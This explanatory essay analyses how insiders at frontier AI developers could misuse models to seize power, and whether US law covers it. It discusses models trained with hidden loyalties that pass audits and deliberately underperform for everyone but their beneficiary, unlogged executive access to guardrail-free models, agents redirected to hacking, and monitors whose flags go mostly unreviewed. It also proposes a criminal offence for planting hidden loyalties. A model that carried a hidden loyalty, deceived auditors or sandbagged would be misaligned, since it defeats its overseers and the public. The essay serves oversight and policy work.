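# Legal rules against insiders seizing control of frontier AI developers' models

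## How could insiders turn a developer's models to their own ends?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. SB 53, a California statute, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and classifies it as "large" if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. Insiders are the engineers, managers and executives at every level, including the chief executive, who have access to the developer's models or authority over them.

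The worry is that an insider could secretly direct the company's most powerful models toward his own ends, even to seize political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of how that might happen. It was published by Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. What US and EU law can do about this threat, as of December 2026, depends a good deal on what each person inside a company is able to do to a model and what they have permission to do.

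### How a company trains, alters and runs a model

A trained model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. In pre-training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting an enormous body of text. In post-training, staff adjust them further, using examples and scored attempts, until the model answers questions, carries out tasks and declines certain requests. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a document describing the behaviour they want, which OpenAI calls a "model spec" and Anthropic calls a constitution. Each company uses post-training to try to make its models match its document.

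Fine-tuning is further training on a finished model, usually with far less data than the original training. It can change a model's manner, its skills or how readily it refuses requests. Technical staff routinely fine-tune models for ordinary research. This complicates security because, as Forethought points out, any fine-tuning run could produce a model that departs from the spec.

Refusal comes from training, so a company can also leave it out or train it away. The result is a guardrail-free model, which people in the field often call "helpful-only". In a passage that Forethought quotes, OpenAI says these versions comply even when the answer would be unsafe, and that it keeps them for research and out of its products. One decent reason to have them is that a company testing how much its model could help someone build a weapon learns little from a version that refuses to answer.

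Developers start using their models internally well before releasing them. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and still had not released it when Forethought published its paper the following April. During such gaps, the company's employees have a stronger model than anyone outside.

Insiders differ in what they control. Some staff choose training data, others run the fine-tuning that gives a model its character, and others manage the stored weights and the accounts that can access them. Executives allocate computing power and decide what to release. In AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview, Davidson guessed that post-training staff would be best placed to give a model a hidden purpose because they already shape its values, and that help from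 the team that tests for hidden purposes would make them better able to do it. He said he did not know exactly how the companies organise this work.

### Secret loyalties and exclusive access

Two of the mechanisms described in Forethought's report can begin inside an AI company. The report covers presidents and generals as well as company leaders, and much of it concerns autonomous weapons.

An insider could give a model a secret loyalty by deliberately training it to serve a particular person or group without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. "Loyalty" here refers only to the model's behaviour. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists a company executive among the possible beneficiaries, alongside hostile states. The paper's online summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, distinguishes narrow loyalties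 from broad ones. A model with a narrow loyalty might take a single fixed action, such as planting a particular software flaw, when it meets a particular password. A model with a broad loyalty assesses every interaction for a chance to advance its beneficiary's interests and decides for itself how to do so.

The broad kind matters most for a seizure of power because it could spread. AI companies use their current models to build the next ones, and if a secretly loyal model does enough of that work, it can pass the loyalty on. Forethought describes a scenario in which a chief executive has one generation of internal systems corrupt the next, until government departments and then the armed forces run on models loyal to him. In that scenario, even a careful buyer who tests the model at the point of sale is too late, because the tampering happened generations earlier and every generation since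 has worked on passing the tests.

Researchers have already trained narrow secret loyalties into openly available models to study how well auditors could find them (Lamerton and Roger, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026). Similar-looking behavior has also appeared by accident. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended, a by-product of what the model had learned about its maker.

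A loyalty that could carry a coup is much harder, and Davidson told AXRP that a company would struggle to hide one in the models of 2025 because their personalities were too haphazard. Records of the training data survive, and somebody might invent a new test five years later, run it on the stored weights, and "then the game's up". A general-purpose model also wouldn't steer the drones itself, so the loyalty would have to survive into hundreds of specialised military systems, with contractors and security services reviewing the designs. A May 2026 essay, *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais*, likewise argues that a secret loyalty is both trainable and catastrophic only if three conditions hold at the same time, the first being that developers can train the loyalty in at all. These are real obstacles, but several depend on records and tests that a person with enough authority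 can delete or cancel.

Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested another reason to worry less. A company that can train a model to hide its aims should fear that the model is also hiding some other aim from the company. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could have far better tests than any outsider and would have trained the model to pass only the outsiders' tests. But he conceded that an executive who took this fear seriously would be slower to push his models into the military.

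The other mechanism is exclusive access, which requires no tampering with the model. One person or a small group has a model far stronger than any their opponents can get, and uses it for strategy, propaganda, hacking or weapons design. An AI company has this advantage over everyone else by default, as Davidson noted, while a president would have to intervene heavily in a company's development work to get it. Forethought worries more that access will narrow further within the company. As models become more dangerous, management will, with good reason, restrict which employees can use the full version. The chief executive can exempt himself and ask for unmonitored use, arguing that it makes him more productive or reduces the company's legal exposure. He can also assign more computing power to his own projects, which makes the same model more capable for him than for anyone else.

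Exclusive access and secret loyalties each make the other easier to achieve. An executive with sole use of a model that is good at AI research could have it insert a secret loyalty. A secretly loyal model could deliberately perform badly for everyone but him, so that nobody else knew how capable it was. Davidson says it is "basically unclear" whether exclusive access would be enough for a coup if no loyal systems were deployed elsewhere.

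This is worse than an old-fashioned plot because AI can replace human accomplices. Even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, and any of them may refuse an order or talk to a journalist. An executive who wanted to tamper with a prominent model in 2025 would have needed skilled engineers, and Forethought judged that doing it unnoticed would be very difficult. If AI systems that follow the executive's instructions replace those engineers, he no longer needs people who might refuse or report him.

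Insiders could end up misusing a developer's models even if nobody intended to at the start. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management persuades the company that these would hurt productivity. The system will then follow harmful instructions as long as they are legal. These may include training a secret loyalty into the next model, which Forethought suspects is not technically illegal.

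There is no known case of an insider using a frontier model to seize political power. Forethought's report assumes AI far more capable than that of early 2025, surpassing top human experts in fields such as cyber offence, strategic planning and weapons development. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* puts the level at which hidden loyalties become dangerous somewhat lower, at AI that matches human experts in AI research.

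The systems of 2026 have moved some way toward that. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. The company rated its model Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude also writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adopts, but people still set the broad direction, and senior staff still decide whether to train or release a model.

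### Three test cases

Three invented cases, each set in a large frontier developer, give legal rules something definite to work on.

In the private-access case, the chief executive wants the guardrail-free version of the company's newest model, which is still in internal use. Safety researchers use that version through an interface that logs every request. He orders the head of infrastructure to give him access that isn't logged, saying he discusses lawsuits and acquisitions with the model and wants no record of it. One engineer objects, but he overrules her and the staff comply. The board does not know and has not asked. He has authority over the people he instructed, and company policy lets him decide who may use which model, so he has not broken into any system. No one has given him permission to use the model for private ends, but without a log, no one can tell whether he is doing so.

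The hidden-loyalty case concerns two engineers on the post-training team. While preparing the next model for release, they add their own training material so that the model will favour one of them whenever it can do so unnoticed. They enter the work in the company's records as routine. Their jobs entitle them to log in, change training data and start fine-tuning runs, but no superior approved this use of those powers, and any superior would have stopped it. The company is therefore a victim, but it is also the source of the danger, because it will release the model and assure customers and regulators in good faith that the model behaves as documented.

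In the redirected-agents case, an executive who allocates computing power assigns a large share of the company's internal agents to his own projects. Some plan campaigns against politicians he dislikes, and others look for weaknesses in the computer networks of a ministry and an opposition party. The projects have inconspicuous names in the budget. He is allowed to assign agents to company business without asking anyone, but the board has not approved these projects and does not know about them.

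In this last case, logs of the agents' work exist, but hardly anyone would read them. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. Those monitors look for harmful or undesirable behaviour by agents, and may not flag an agent that is following an executive's instructions. The content of the work may also look ordinary. Forethought observes that political misuse can be hard to distinguish from lawful activity such as lobbying, and that searching for a vulnerability is also the first step in repairing it, so misuse may be apparent only from a pattern across many sessions.

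Many of the legal rules that might apply depend on whether a person acted without authority or exceeded it. The two engineers clearly exceeded theirs. The case of the executive with the agents is less clear, because that executive had power over the resources but misused it. The chief executive can say that the decision was his to make.

### Why a chief executive is harder to stop than a rogue employee

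Rogue employees are a familiar threat to security planners. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of tampering with AI models, lists them in a table of attackers. They have legitimate access and know the systems, but they can reach only what their access and expertise allow, and they face prosecution if caught. Other people in the company maintain those limits. A manager decides what an employee can open, a security team can check what the employee did, and the company can call the police.

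A chief executive has authority over all of these people. He can grant himself a permission or tell someone else to grant it. He can dismiss an engineer who objects, which will discourage others from objecting. He can have a written policy changed if it is in his way, and the security staff who would investigate him work for him. Employees may notice what is happening, but Forethought expects that they would still find it hard to prevent. For these reasons, Forethought treats senior executives as the gravest insider threat and wants security measures that work against them too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* similarly calls for "zero-trust" controls on training, under which nobody, including executives, has standing access by virtue of rank.

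The measures are mostly familiar from other industries. Forethought lists approval by several people for access to guardrail-free models, logs that somebody reviews, and a digital fingerprint of the weights, taken straight after training, that would expose later changes. It also recommends separation of duties, with different teams controlling different stages of development. Davidson told AXRP that if the people who train a model can read the testing team's code, they can teach the model to pass the tests. Separating duties would greatly hinder the two engineers in the hidden-loyalty case. It does less against someone who manages both teams, and requiring two people's approval offers little protection when one of them can fire the other.

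### Law, company policy and safeguards that a leader can remove

Forethought places possible rules on a scale from internal company policy to statute, with options such as public commitments, industry standards and conditions on government funding in between. Company policies are easier to make than laws, but also easier to remove. The difference hardly matters for an ordinary employee, who can change neither. But a chief executive may be able to repeal a policy in an afternoon, while repealing a statute would require a legislature.

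Although that is an argument for law, Forethought considers model specs and the terms of contracts between AI companies and governments the most tractable approaches. It asks governments to require its safeguards through procurement and regulation as well as statute. It also warns that strict rules might greatly reduce productivity, which would make them harder to adopt and give a power-seeking leader a respectable excuse for scrapping them. The dangerous capabilities might be developed before good rules are in place. It is also unclear how an AI system instructed to obey the law should act when the parties to a dispute disagree about what the law is.

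Forethought accepts that a leader determined to seize power could remove many safeguards, but it still expects them to help, largely because it thinks many would-be usurpers are opportunists. In its example, a leader starts using an unrestricted model with no plan to seize power. The model generates an argument that doing so would best serve his objectives, along with a plan that leaves him room for denial. A restriction on access might prevent that conversation, even if he could have lifted the restriction. Forethought offers no data for its view that many usurpers are opportunists, and such data would be hard to get. The view does fit the private-access case, where the chief executive may at first want only convenience.

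Removing a reporting duty or a shared decision-making power also takes something away from other powerful people, who may resist. If a safeguard imposes little burden and its purpose is well understood, a leader will struggle to find an innocent reason for dropping it. Forethought also appeals to self-interest, arguing that all executives have reason to accept limits now because none can be sure that he, and not a rival, will get the chance to seize control.

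The argument that removing safeguards exposes an executive is the stronger one, because it does not depend on guessing what he secretly wants. A chief executive who must abolish logging in front of his security staff, his board and a regulator warns them before he gains anything. This protection works only if people notice the change and are free to act. It weakens as AI agents take over the reviewing, and little of it remains when the only people who learn of the change are people he can dismiss.

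## What does general law already forbid, and would a new offence help?

Several US criminal laws apply to anyone who misuses a company's computers, secrets or money, whatever the company makes. They cover the two engineers in the hidden-loyalty case fairly well, but they cover the executives in the other two cases much less well, mainly because most of these laws depend on whether someone had permission, and executives are the people who give it.

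### Computer crime

The main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the federal anti-hacking law. A central provision makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorization or by exceeding one's authorization. The Act defines exceeding authorized access as using that access to get or change information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter" (quoted in Gibson Dunn 2021). Prosecutors used to read this definition as covering someone who was allowed into a system but used it for a forbidden purpose.

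The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to access the database. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that a person has to enter a part of a computer that is off-limits to him, and that a bad purpose is not enough. The majority feared that the government's reading would criminalise millions of people who break workplace computer rules. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* also quotes their objection that guilt would depend on whether an employer had worded its rule as a limit on "use" or on "access". The majority called their own test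 a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", but did not settle how a wrongdoer has to get past the gate.

This nearly settles the private-access case. The head of infrastructure granted access on the chief executive's orders, so only the chief executive's purpose in using the model is in question. The executive in the redirected-agents case could already assign agents to projects, so he had access too. A neighbouring clause on computer fraud, in the official text on GovInfo, excludes anyone who obtains only computer time worth $5,000 or less in a year. A large share of a frontier developer's agents would cost far more than that. But the clause still requires access without authorization or in excess of it, so it probably doesn't cover him either.

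He faces more legal risk from what his agents do outside the company. If they break into the ministry's network, they do so without the ministry's permission, and federal law treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as though he had done it himself, so he could not blame the agents. Attempted break-ins are also crimes. Listing weaknesses that are visible from outside may not be, so he could prepare most of a cyberattack before committing a computer crime.

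A different clause fits the two engineers better. It punishes anyone who knowingly sends "a program, information, code, or command" to a computer and thereby intentionally causes "damage without authorization". The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A fine-tuning run is a set of commands, and making a model secretly favour one of its makers arguably impairs its integrity. The engineers would answer that altering models is their job. An IT manager who deleted his employer's files as he was leaving the job tried a similar defence in *United States v. Thomas* (2017). A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because nobody had permitted that particular damage.

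The engineers' lawyer would have a better argument that the training run caused no "damage", since the model may work as well as ever for nearly everyone. If the chief executive had ordered the same training run, his lawyer could argue that the company had permitted it.

### Trade secrets and the Ding case

The weights of an unreleased model are an obvious trade secret. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences covering the theft of trade secrets. The first, economic espionage, requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or someone acting for one. The second, called theft of trade secrets, requires no foreign involvement, but the thief must intend the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and must intend or know that the theft will harm the owner.

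Prosecutors used both offences against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the original indictment alleged that he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until May 2023. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models. During that time, he was discussing a senior job with a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company in China. Prosecutors said that while he was there promoting it, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as though he was at the office.

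In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The trade-secret convictions stood, each carrying a maximum of ten years. The sentencing guidelines suggested zero to six months, but Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day. Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network.

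The espionage counts failed partly because of timing. Chhabria's order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme only later in 2023. The defence lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, add that a defendant's ineptitude can also weaken the proof of intent. This is a problem for any law meant to stop a seizure of power. If Forethought is right that many usurpers are opportunists, an insider may get hold of the model first and decide what to do with it a year later. An offence that requires him to have a particular grand purpose when he takes the model will not cover him.

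Even the surviving offence fits the three test cases badly, because nobody in them takes a secret out of the company. The chief executive uses the model on the company's own machines, and the engineers add something to the model. The statute does forbid altering a trade secret without authorization, so a prosecutor could try charging the engineers, but would have to prove that they wanted an economic benefit from the secret. Neither offence clearly covers someone who wants political power rather than money and does not serve a foreign government.

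Ding's case was also easier than a case against a chief executive would be. Google detected the theft, reported it and testified, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Even with Google's help, the indictment came 22 months after the first alleged upload and the sentence more than four years after.

### Fraud, conspiracy and sedition

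Wire fraud is the federal offence of scheming to get money or property by deception, using electronic communications. It suits the redirected-agents case better than the hacking law does, because computing power is expensive, it belongs to the company, and the executive has hidden its use under dull names in the budget. He would reply that he had discretion over the resources and that the projects served the company's political or security interests. A jury might not believe him, but someone would first have to read the budget closely enough to question those entries.

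The other two cases are weaker as fraud. The engineers deceived their employer, but they wanted a model that would later favour them, and the Supreme Court requires wire fraud to target money or property in a traditional sense. It has also limited "honest services" fraud, which once covered many betrayals of an employer's trust, to bribes and kickbacks. If the planted loyalty later diverts a customer's money to one of the engineers, that is fraud, but by then the model is in use. The chief executive could get into trouble if the company has told investors that it logs all use of its guardrail-free models, but the crime would be the false statement. A company that had made no such promise could give him unlogged access without lying to anyone.

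Conspiracy law applies earlier than the other laws. Under the general federal statute, two or more people commit a crime when they agree to commit a federal offence and one of them takes a step towards it. The engineers could be guilty before their training run finishes, provided the run itself would be a crime. The chief executive and his head of infrastructure also made an agreement, but what they agreed to do appears to be legal.

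Seditious conspiracy, which carries up to twenty years in prison, covers agreements to overthrow the government, obstruct the execution of federal law or seize federal property, but only if the plotters intend to use force. An insider who plans to win through propaganda, blackmail or corrupting models before the government buys them may not intend to use force until very late, if ever. It is unsettled whether disabling a ministry's computers counts as force. One person acting alone can commit the separate offence of rebellion or insurrection, but that offence requires an uprising.

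Both conspiracy offences also require a second guilty person, and an AI system is not a person with whom anyone can conspire. An executive who planned a takeover using AI agents and no colleagues would therefore commit neither offence. Conspiracy law gives prosecutors their best chance to step in early, but they would lose that chance in these automated cases, where they would need it most.

A prosecutor could argue that the chief executive's permission was invalid. Officers owe a duty of loyalty to the company, so an officer who uses its property for private ends arguably cannot authorise himself to do so. That argument is respectable in a civil suit brought by the board but riskier in a criminal trial, where judges tend to resolve real doubts about a statute's meaning in the defendant's favour. It also depends on showing that the ends were private, and in the private-access case there are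 no logs to help show this.

### Drafting an offence of hidden loyalty

A narrower statute could avoid the question of permission altogether by forbidding the secret training itself. Its core might run as follows. A person commits an offence if he:

1. trains or alters an AI model, or causes a person or an AI system to do so, so that the model tends to advance the interests of a particular person or group;
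2. hides that tendency, or whom it serves, from an organisation that deploys the model or from those responsible for evaluating it; and
3. knows of the tendency and intends it to operate while hidden.

Research and testing would be exempt if the experimenters write down beforehand what they are planting and in which model, give that record to someone they have no power to instruct, and keep the model out of ordinary use.

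The word "causes" covers executives, who would order staff or agents to do the work. The draft does not mention the company's permission, so a chief executive could not escape liability by granting it. The third element excludes accidents such as Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's opinions. The draft also does not require proof that anyone wanted political power, which seems wise after the Ding case. Legislators could still set a heavier sentence for someone who intended the model for a government or an army.

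The draft must not criminalise ordinary business, and customised models are meant to favour someone. Suppose a bank pays a developer to fine-tune an assistant that recommends the bank's own savings accounts. The bank, which deploys the model, knows exactly what it does, and the developer's evaluators can know too. Nobody has committed an offence, even if the bank keeps the details from its rivals.

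A harder case is a price-comparison site that has trained its seemingly neutral assistant to prefer a sponsor, without shoppers knowing. This is still not an offence under the wording above, and consumer-protection law already forbids deceptive trade practices. Adding users to the second element would catch the site, but also a good deal of ordinary advertising. If the element omits users, however, a chief executive whose company runs its own chatbot could claim that the organisation deploying the model knew about the loyalty because he knew. The statute would therefore need a further rule that what the beneficiary and his helpers know does not count as the organisation's knowledge.

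Read literally, the draft also covers a developer that quietly trains its model to speak well of the developer's own products and sells the model to other firms. Prison seems excessive for that. A threshold would help, for instance that the tendency must lead the model to act against the deploying organisation in some serious way. Lawyers would argue over "serious", as they do over similar words in many criminal statutes, but what the two engineers did would count as serious on most plausible readings.

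The research exemption matters because researchers such as Lamerton and Roger already plant loyalties in models to test auditors, and these tests are worthless if the auditors know the answer. But the exemption is also the first excuse a guilty insider would use. If the chief executive could sign it himself, his permission would in effect become a defence again, so someone outside his control has to hold the record.

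Such an offence would apply to the engineers at the time of training, before release, and prosecutors would not have to argue about "damage". It would not cover the private-access case, because nobody trains a model there, and it would cover the redirected-agents case only if the agents began altering models. Prosecutors would still have to find the loyalty and show who put it there. A prison term would not deter a man who expects to control the government that would prosecute him, but it might deter the people whose help he needs. An engineer ordered to build in the loyalty could refuse on the ground that it is a crime. The engineer could also report the order as a crime, which matters where a whistleblower law protects only reports of lawbreaking.

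### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

As AI agents take over the engineers' work, they will receive the order instead. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers build agents to be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders, and would also refuse to carry out legal orders by illegal means. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do the people it works for more harm than good. An AI henchman may be a better accomplice than a human, because it has no reason to testify in return for a lighter sentence and its memory may be erasable.

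The comparison comes from the law of agency, under which an employee has no duty to carry out an unlawful instruction and is personally liable if he does. That law developed on the assumption that every agent is a human being with his own legal obligations. O'Keefe and colleagues think that penalties after the event are too weak in the most dangerous settings, and suggest that anyone deploying an AI agent there should first have to show that it follows the law. They argue for this most firmly in government and are unsure how far to extend it. A secret loyalty would start in a frontier developer's internal research, which is not their central example.

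In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) himself points out a legal difficulty with the proposal. The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so telling them to follow the law is at present "a bit like saying 'cows should follow the law'". An agent that copies a rival's files has broken no law, although the person who sent it may have.

One reply is to treat an agent as acting illegally if a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use such wording, referring to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. This approach needs no new legal category. O'Keefe doubts that it will last, because agents may soon do things no human could, such as copying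 themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. The approach also fails for laws written only for AI systems, since a human could not break them.

He prefers to impose real duties on agents without giving them rights. O'Keefe and colleagues call an entity in that position a "legal actor". They note that the law already does the reverse for young children, who have rights but fewer duties than adults. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for an existing analogue in Spanish law and questions whether the idea is technically feasible.

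Many crimes require intent or knowledge, and critics object that software has neither. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts can't observe a person's intent directly either, and infer it from conduct and circumstances. For an AI agent, they could use its instructions, training and written reasoning. They add that a designer can often ignore the question of intent, because an agent that never makes a false statement to get someone's property complies with the law against doing so, whether or not it is capable of meaning to deceive. This argument is persuasive for false statements but works less well for hidden loyalty, where the same training run is a crime or an experiment depending on who knows about it. An agent asked to plant a loyalty "for research" would have to check whether the claim was true, so the record exempting research would need to be one that the agent could look up and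 the person giving the order could not forge.

Law-following AI may not stop the chief executive in the private-access case. He asked for a model without guardrails, and if its makers count obedience to law as a guardrail, the model will lack it. Law-following agents elsewhere in the company could still refuse to help him commit a crime, but planting a secret loyalty may not be a crime, as Forethought suspects.

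On this view, the new offence would matter more for its effect on AI systems than for the prosecutions it led to. An AI agent that follows the law would have to refuse the training run as soon as it was ordered, however senior the person giving the order, provided it recognised that the run was an offence. Forethought recommends that developers write this refusal into their own rules for AI research systems without waiting for legislation, along with a refusal to help anyone get around security. A chief executive could repeal those rules, like any other company policy.

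Neither the offence nor obedience to the law would have changed what happened to the logs. In the private-access case, a human engineer at least objected. A law-following agent in the same job would have had no legal ground to refuse, unless another rule made the unlogged access itself unlawful.

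## Do the laws of California, New York and Illinois cover insider takeover?

General law does not forbid a chief executive from using his company's model without logs. California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes aimed specifically at frontier developers, and one of these statutes might forbid it. California's legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as its concerns, and New York and Illinois borrowed most of the California statute's wording. None of the three statutes mentions insiders who want political power. Whether they cover such insiders depends on a few definitions that are nearly the same in all three states.

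### Coverage, dates and penalties

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 but signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then in March 2026 signed an amendment that replaced its whole text with one much closer to California's. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the amendment as the result of negotiations with lawmakers. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments to the Senate's text. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate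 Frontier AI* (2026).

In December 2026, only California's law is in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois will not require developers to have a safety framework, the document that matters most for insider threats, until 1 January 2028.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two thresholds, one for computing power and one for yearly revenue. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a large enough training run. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total, and affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million revenue threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains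 that a company that only licenses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. These laws therefore do not cover an insider at a cloud provider that stores the weights.

It is unclear which companies meet the thresholds. In January 2026, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organisation, could name only two publicly known frontier developers in its *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. The count is probably low because companies publish little about their training runs. New York and Illinois will require large developers to register and will publish lists of those that have, which should help.

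Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and periodically send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must disclose it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit from 2028, and both California and Illinois protect some employees who report problems. New York's final text has neither an audit requirement nor employee protections, according to MultiState's *New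 York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to large developers, even though smaller frontier developers share some of the duties. A well-funded new company with an extremely capable model but little revenue could fail to report an incident without risking these fines.

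The company pays the fines, not the insider. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to incur it. A fine could still matter to a company that cares about its reputation, but it is unlikely to deter an executive who expects to run the government.

### How much harm, and in how many incidents?

Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", so the term's exclusions matter. Its definition starts broadly, covering foreseeable and material risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk before anyone outside the company has access to it. A company might argue that its chief executive's private use of a model is not the developer's own use, but the company would still have developed and stored the model.

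The risk must also be that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count.

A violent coup could easily cause that much harm, but a bloodless one might cause none. Suppose an executive uses a model to blackmail legislators and flood an election with propaganda until a friendly government takes office. Nobody has died, and control of a government is not property in any ordinary sense. Insiders would have good reason to prefer a bloodless takeover, since it needs fewer accomplices and gives the army less cause to intervene.

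All the harm must also arise from "a single incident". LawAI points out that the definition might therefore exclude the risk from a model that could cause hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. A secret loyalty raises the same problem, because it might work through thousands of small favours, none large enough to count. The statutes do not define "incident", so a state could argue that a coordinated campaign is a single incident. California's Act also requires courts to construe it liberally in line with its purposes. But a company deciding whether to report something is likely to choose the narrower reading.

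All three laws exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government. An illegal seizure of power would not qualify for this exception, but if an insider were working with a president, the legality of their actions might be in dispute. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. An executive with allies in the federal government might obtain a contract that required secrecy about some use of the model.

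### Weapons assistance

Even a large enough harm counts only if the model causes it in one of the ways the statute lists. The simplest is giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This clause applies regardless of who asked for the help or whether anyone was supervising, so it covers a guardrail-free model helping a chief executive design a pathogen, just as it would if a terrorist had asked. The main exception is for information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form.

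This is the clearest connection between the private-access case and SB 53. If the company's guardrail-free model could give that kind of help, an assessment of the risks from internal use should consider who can use the model without leaving a record. The definition requires only a foreseeable and material risk that somebody will ask it about pathogens, even if the chief executive never does.

However, the list of weapons leaves out all conventional weapons, including autonomous drones, which feature heavily in Forethought's account of AI-enabled coups.

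### Crimes that a human directs

The next item covers a model that carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. It applies only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". LawAI concludes that the Act therefore omits any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs a model to commit, "no matter how large the scale". On this reading, catastrophic risk covers only weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

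That would be an awkward result in the redirected-agents case. The statute would apply if the agents broke into the ministry's network on their own initiative and caused enough damage, but not if an executive guided them through the same attack. Closer control by the executive would therefore make these duties less likely to apply to his company.

But the statute does not use LawAI's word "directs", and directing an agent is different from supervising it. Suppose the executive orders several thousand agents on a Friday evening to get into the ministry's network, and looks at the results on Monday. Over the weekend the agents choose their targets, write their tools and break in. He directed the attack, but it is hard to say that he supervised it. The statute requires oversight to be "meaningful", so the company's ordinary monitoring may not count either if people read only a tiny share of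 what the monitors flag, as they do at Anthropic.

A prosecutor might go further and argue that a wrongdoer's own supervision never counts, because oversight means a check by someone who is supposed to prevent wrongdoing. This argument is harder to win because the statute also mentions "intervention" and "supervision", and an executive who corrects his agents every hour is doing both.

So LawAI's reading seems right for an attack that somebody steers closely, and doubtful for one that somebody orders and then leaves alone. The difference will matter more as agents become able to work longer without help, because more of the crimes that humans order will go unsupervised. A developer assessing its risks honestly should already include these cases, but one that wants to leave them out can cite LawAI's reading, at least until a court decides.

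Another gap is that the list of crimes omits bribery, illegal surveillance, election fraud and sedition, though it includes extortion, which could cover blackmailing a legislator. The executive's agents who plan smear campaigns against politicians may not be committing a crime. Even the agents looking for weaknesses in the ministry's network may not yet have carried out a "cyberattack", which SB 53 does not define. Conduct that does qualify must also meet the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

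### Does a secretly loyal model evade control?

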